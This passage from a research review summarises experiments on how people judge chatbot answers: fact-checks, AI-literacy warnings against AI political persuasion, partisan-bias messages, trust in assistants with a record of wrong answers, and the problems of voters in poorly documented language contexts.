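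Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. The comparison mostly shows that readers benefit from clear, correct verdicts. It does not show that they prefer human fact-checkers, because the human fact-checks always gave the right verdict and also commented on the publisher's reliability. The researchers also added the human fact-check group about a year after the others, so they did not randomly assign people between that group and the rest.

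Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline, those who opened it were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly called false. DeVerna and colleagues caution that participants chose which assessments to open. Some may have already believed the headline and been looking for confirmation.

### Warnings before the conversation

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning says that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions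 with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against their initial view.

People who saw the warning changed their views about 48% less than people who did not, give or take roughly 11 percentage points. Telling them which side the model would argue for made no clear difference beyond the general warning.

The reduction looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, or roughly a quarter. The comparison is rough because the averages weight the topics differently, but it makes the 48% figure less certain than its margin of error suggests.

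DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people hear that it favors the other party. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

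Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also described the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photo of him with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. A neutral notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them had no detectable effect.

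Participants who saw the stronger message wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this extra effort fits better with people defending their side than with people checking the model's claims.

### Discernment or distrust

A useful warning would make readers reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones. Neither experiment can show whether its warning did this, because neither compared the warning's effect on right answers with its effect on wrong ones.

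Suppose readers accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Their discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 10 points. A warning that lowers both rates by 20 points leaves discernment unchanged. If 90 of the chatbot's 100 answers are right, that warning makes readers reject 18 more right answers and only two more wrong ones. A warning that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and of right ones by two would raise discernment to 28 points. Both warnings would look successful in a study that measured only whether readers believed less.

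Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the warning in their experiments makes people more discerning or just more skeptical. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which chance could easily explain, so the warning did not simply turn people against AI. But a person can keep her general opinion of AI and still resist everything it tells her in one conversation.

The effect of the partisan messages looks more like plain distrust. The messages made people resist a chatbot's corrections of their misconceptions, and slightly lowered their trust in AI and their willingness to let it challenge their opinions again. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore lead supporters to resist accurate corrections as well as manipulation.

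### Readers who have no way to check

People can learn which assistants to trust if they find out when the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of five hard questions with an AI assistant. Most of the questions were about physics, probability or logic, and none required political knowledge. Some assistants had a record of always arguing for the right answer, and others had a record of always arguing for the wrong one.

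When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that talking with an unreliable assistant is not enough for people to recognize that it is unreliable. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the assistants with bad records had been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

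Voters seldom get such prompt feedback. Someone who relies on an outdated deadline for correcting her ballot may learn of the mistake only after the election, or never. A voter with a local newspaper and a good election website can compare sources, but where neither exists, or neither is in a language she reads well, she may have to judge the chatbot's answer by its wording alone.

None of these experiments studied readers in underrepresented contexts. Most participants were American or British adults recruited online, and some were American students. The bilingual readers spoke languages with a lot of text online. Readers in underrepresented contexts could be better judges than these participants because they have local knowledge. For example, a resident may know that a clerk retired last year even if no website reports it. But they may also have less experience catching chatbots in errors,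 which could make them worse judges.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence may also work less well for speakers of African languages. In Steyvers's study, the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so wording that reflected it could give readers useful information. In Grimbly's tests in African languages, models' confidence distinguished them only about as well as Steyvers's readers did with ordinary explanations, so even wording that conveyed it perfectly would give a Wolof speaker little help in spotting a wrong answer.

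A direct test would show people real chatbot answers about their own local elections, some right and some wrong, in the language they normally use. Researchers could randomly give some participants a warning, some an official page and some both, then measure how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Repeating the test in a well-documented place would show how much of any difference comes from having other sources to check.
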